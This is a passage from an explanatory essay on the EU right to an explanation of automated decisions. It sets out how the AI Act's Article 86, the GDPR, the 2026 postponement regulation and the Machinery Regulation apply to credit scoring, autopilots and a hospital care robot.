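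Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit and access to essential public services such as healthcare. The law firm Steptoe points out that the article excludes safety components used in managing road traffic and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so CK would still use the GDPR.

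The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should carry over to Article 86. This is plausible, since both laws use the word for a similar purpose, but the Court hasn't ruled on it. BEUC also wants official guidelines that would have organisations explain such decisions without being asked and require them to give reasons if they refuse a request for an explanation.

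The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, adopted the month before, postponed parts of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter and was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it concerns "high-risk" systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

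If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act will apply to its operators only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A public hospital that installed its drug allocation system in 2026 might therefore have until 2030 to comply, and a private hospital that never changed its system significantly might never have to. The GDPR right has no such delay for older systems.

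### Whether one can stand in for the other

None of these regimes allows an organisation to substitute a proof for an explanation it must give someone, or explanations for the evidence of safety it must give a certifier. They allow proofs to replace only tests, as under DO-333.

Several regimes require an organisation either to verify its system or to explain its decisions, but not both. An airline passenger benefits from years of verification but has no right to hear why the autopilot turned. Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation, but the GDPR didn't require it to have its formula certified before using it. The difference is partly reasonable, because a passenger can do little with an explanation in mid-air, whereas CK could correct her data or contest the result. Leaving credit scoring without an independent check is less reasonable, since people who never ask for an explanation may also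 have wrong scores.

From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of systems for the uses in Annex III to show that their systems meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The people affected will be able to ask for the reasons behind decisions. The Act doesn't require formal proof, and providers will mostly assess their own systems. According to the 2026 regulation, biometric systems are the only ones among the Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessors.

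These regimes do not clearly cover the care robot. If the father's call counted as personal data and the robot's departure as a decision that significantly affected him, he might have a right to an explanation under the GDPR. His daughter could exercise that right only on his behalf. The robot would probably count as machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved out of the AI Act's main product rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028.

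The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closest to requiring a machine to explain itself. If autonomous machinery has "self-evolving" behaviour, such as learned behaviour, manufacturers must, where relevant, design it to tell its operators what it is about to do and why. On the ward, the operators would be the staff, so the daughter would have to ask a nurse. The requirement also wouldn't cover a robot that followed only fixed, hand-written rules, even though engineers can make that kind of robot's explanations faithful most easily.
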